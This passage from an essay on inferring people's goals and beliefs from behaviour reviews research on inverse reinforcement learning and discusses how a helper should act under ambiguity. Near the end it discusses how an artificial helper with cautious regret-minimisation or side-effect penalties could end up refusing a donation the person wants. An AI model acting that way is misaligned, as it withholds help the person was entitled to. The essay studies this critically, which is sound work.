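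Trying the treatments in new places would not settle the matter directly, because no patient can both take a treatment and not take it.

### Assuming the goals or assuming the beliefs

An observer usually knows neither a person's goals nor her beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists try to infer them from behavior. Suppose a person can be in any of ten situations, with two options in each. Ten probabilities, one for each situation, describe everything she does. Describing her beliefs about which situation will follow each option takes another 180 numbers, and describing her goals takes more. Researchers therefore have to assume something about her beliefs or goals to infer the rest.

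Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether elite professionals serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In equilibrium, every serving strategy would give the server the same chance of winning the service game. The data contradict this, and most of the servers could have won significantly more often with a different strategy. Rawat and Rust explain that the researchers could estimate the servers' beliefs because they took the goal as known. They counted winning the service game as 1 and losing it as 0, and gave no weight to anything else, including individual points. They also restricted the form those beliefs could take. Under these assumptions, servers choose badly because they are wrong about which serves work.

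Another interpreter could say that the servers know which serves work but also want something besides winning, such as saving a favourite serve for later in the match. We face the same choice with Karl, who could be mistaken about coins or have a peculiar taste for betting on tails. Professionals have obvious reasons to want to win, so it is sensible to assume that they do. But this assumption comes from what we know about professional sport, and the directions of the serves would fit other goals too.

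Economists more often make the opposite assumption, called *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They then try to work out what people want. Rawat and Rust point out that the researcher must also know or work out how much people discount the future, and must assume something more about their goals, such as the value of one option in every situation. If that value is wrong, the model may fit past choices perfectly and still predict future ones incorrectly.

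For example, suppose a woman walks to work through a park, past a bakery that is open half the time. She may value the walk itself at 1, or she may care nothing for the walk and value passing an open bakery at 2. The route has an expected value of 1 either way, so she behaves the same way until the bakery closes for good. After that, she will keep walking through the park only if she valued the walk itself. Rawat and Rust mention a simulated four-legged robot that had a similar problem. It had learned from an expert by a method that didn't separate the goal from the way its body moved, and it failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. With a method designed to separate the two, the robot developed a new way of crawling.

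Assumptions like these can pass tests. In one case that Rawat and Rust cite, researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. A success of this kind counts only against rivals that predict something else for the treated group.

### Watching the agent in more places

The woman's route would have been easier to interpret if the observer had also watched her in a town where the park had no bakery. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this kind of evidence can achieve. They set aside the choice of unit and zero, which leaves the ambiguity that comes from seeing the agent in too few places.

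In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square, x. It may want only to reach x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it when that adds no steps. The experimenter moves the walls, and the agent's new route shows that it likes y. In another maze, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If a reward loses a fifth of its value with each step of delay, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 shows that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

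Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can give any action any consequences needs surprisingly few experiments. With 100 squares, the experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent stay where it is or swap. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best square, so seven rounds are enough to find the best, and another seven find the worst.
2. In every other square, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the best square or the worst. Adjusting the odds seven times fixes the value of every square to within 1 per cent of the distance from worst to best.

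That makes 21 experiments. Ramsey used gambles in much the same way to measure utility.

Real experimenters have less power. In a simulation where the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh found that even the best method using a single maze was off by more than 5 on the reward of some square, when the highest reward was 10. They therefore designed a procedure that chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possibilities as it can.

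The proof also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and understands every maze. It therefore cannot refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose rival explanations include agents that avoid what they want. And to find out whether the cook hopes for life on remote planets, an experimenter would need to give her a real choice about whether those planets have life.

### Which uses tolerate the remaining ambiguity

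An observer may not need to eliminate every rival assignment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which uses of an inferred goal are safe when several goals fit the agent's behavior. The answer depends on how the observer thinks the agent chooses. Suppose a woman can have tea, coffee or water, and always has tea. An observer who assumes she chooses perfectly can confidently serve her tea, but he cannot tell whether to bring coffee or water if the tea runs out. Suppose instead she has tea on 80 days out of 100, coffee on 15 and water on 5. If he assumes she makes worse choices less often, he can infer that she prefers coffee to water.

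Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the agent chooses perfectly, the observer can recover her best courses of action but usually can't rank the others. If she chooses noisily, in either of the two ways researchers most often assume, he can rank every course of action correctly. Both results hold only for the setting in which he watched her.

The observer has no guarantee in a new setting. If the effects of the agent's actions differ slightly, or the observer applies the inferred goal with a slightly different discount rate, a goal that fitted her old behaviour perfectly can be as wrong as the paper's measure allows. Suppose, for example, that the agent values a reward that comes a day later at 0.9 of its full value, and that anyone who enters a certain room has to leave it the next day. The observer can add to her real goals a bonus of 900 for entering the room and a penalty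 of 1,000 for leaving it. Since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, the additions never change what she does. But a helper who adopts these goals and uses a rate of 0.91 will calculate 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If nothing else she wants is worth as much as 10, he will keep her out of the room whatever else she loses by it.

Nobody would seriously attribute such goals to a person, and Lewis's presumption against artificial contents would exclude them. The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that fitting past behaviour guarantees nothing in other situations, but it leaves open how often ordinary inferences go wrong.

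The observer may also be mistaken about how the agent chooses, though some mistakes are harmless. If he misjudges how noisy her choices are, he scales all the gaps between her utilities by the same factor, which only changes the unit. With one of the two noisy models, he will also identify her best options correctly as long as she takes every option sometimes and her best option most often. If he assumes she chooses perfectly, however, any kind of error can mislead him. Under all three models, even a small mistake about her discount rate or about how her actions affect the world can mislead him.

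Applying these methods to people is likely to cause problems. In all three models, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, but much psychological research suggests that a delay matters more to people when it comes soon. Someone may care a lot whether a treat comes today or tomorrow, but hardly at all whether it comes in 100 days or 101. Skalse and Abate conclude that anyone using these methods to find out what people want should be cautious and check the results.

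### Acting for someone else

A helper often knows things the person he is helping does not, and can do things she can't. He may therefore have to choose between assignments whose differences would never matter to someone who only wanted to predict her behaviour.

The donor discussed earlier will never learn whether her charity is honest. She expects and wants it to be honest on the ordinary assignment and crooked on the permuted one, but she gives on both. Suppose a friend who manages her money discovers that the charity is honest. The table shows what each choice would be worth to her.

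| | Give to the honest charity | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assignment | 10 | 0 |
| Permuted assignment | −100 | 0 |

The friend could give, as she would have done. The two assignments agree about her behaviour, so he wouldn't have to choose between them. But then his discovery would make no difference to what he does. If he had found out that the charity was crooked, he would still have sent it her money, even though on the ordinary assignment she strongly wants not to fund a crooked charity.

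He could instead act only on what all the best assignments agree on, just as one might count a claim about her wishes as true only if it holds on every one of them. This works well when the assignments overlap. If she prefers keeping her money to burning it on both, he knows not to burn it. But here neither option is better on both assignments, so he can't use the rule to choose. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because it means keeping the money, which is the worse option on the ordinary assignment.

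A cautious friend might try to minimise his greatest possible regret. If he gives and the permuted assignment is correct, she loses 100. If he keeps the money and the ordinary assignment is correct, she misses out on 10, so he keeps it. If he can leave the decision to chance, his best choice by this standard is to give with a probability of 1 in 11, which limits the expected regret to about 9 on either assignment. He would then usually refuse to support an honest charity because she might like frauds.

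The calculation also compares utilities across two assignments, each with an arbitrary unit. If every utility on the permuted assignment were divided by 100, the assignment would fit her behaviour equally well, but the possible loss from giving would fall from 100 to 1 and the friend would give. His caution therefore depends on a choice of scale that her behaviour cannot justify.

The remaining policy is to add an assumption and state it openly. The friend might assume that people who give to charity want the charity to be honest. He would then give to this one, but would have withheld the money if it had turned out to be dishonest. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because he could not have learned it by observing her. It may be false of her, and a helper who relies on many such assumptions may serve his own idea of a sensible person instead. But the other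 policies also require assumptions. Minimising regret requires a common scale, and acting on what the best assignments share requires deciding which assignments are best. If the friend states his assumption, other people can at least see it and dispute it.

How soon someone serving an agent's wishes must choose between rival assignments depends on whether they would ever lead to different behaviour. A tennis coach who thinks a player is choosing his serves badly can show him which ones win most often. If the player changes his strategy, he was probably mistaken before. If he accepts the figures and carries on, he probably wants something besides winning the game, and forcing him to change would not help him. The test is imperfect because new information can alter what someone seems to want, as it did with language models that received accurate probabilities. Still, a coach who can run the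 test has little reason to assume the answer. Until he has run it, he can limit his advice to changes that would help under either explanation.

Artificial helpers face the same choice. Skalse and Abate suggest combining goals inferred from behaviour with other sources of data, or using planning methods that allow for error in the inferred goal. Some of these methods penalise side effects. This is sensible when a mistake would be hard to reverse, but the designer has to decide what counts as a side effect. If the designer counts leaving the donor's money alone as having no effect, and the penalty is large enough, the machine will never give the money to the honest charity.

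The friend can tell the donor what he is assuming and let her correct him. This protects her against many errors, such as his overlooking an unusual wish to support only local charities. But it would not expose the permuted assignment, because her answers are part of the behaviour on which the two assignments agree. On either assignment, she would tell him that she wants the charity to be honest.
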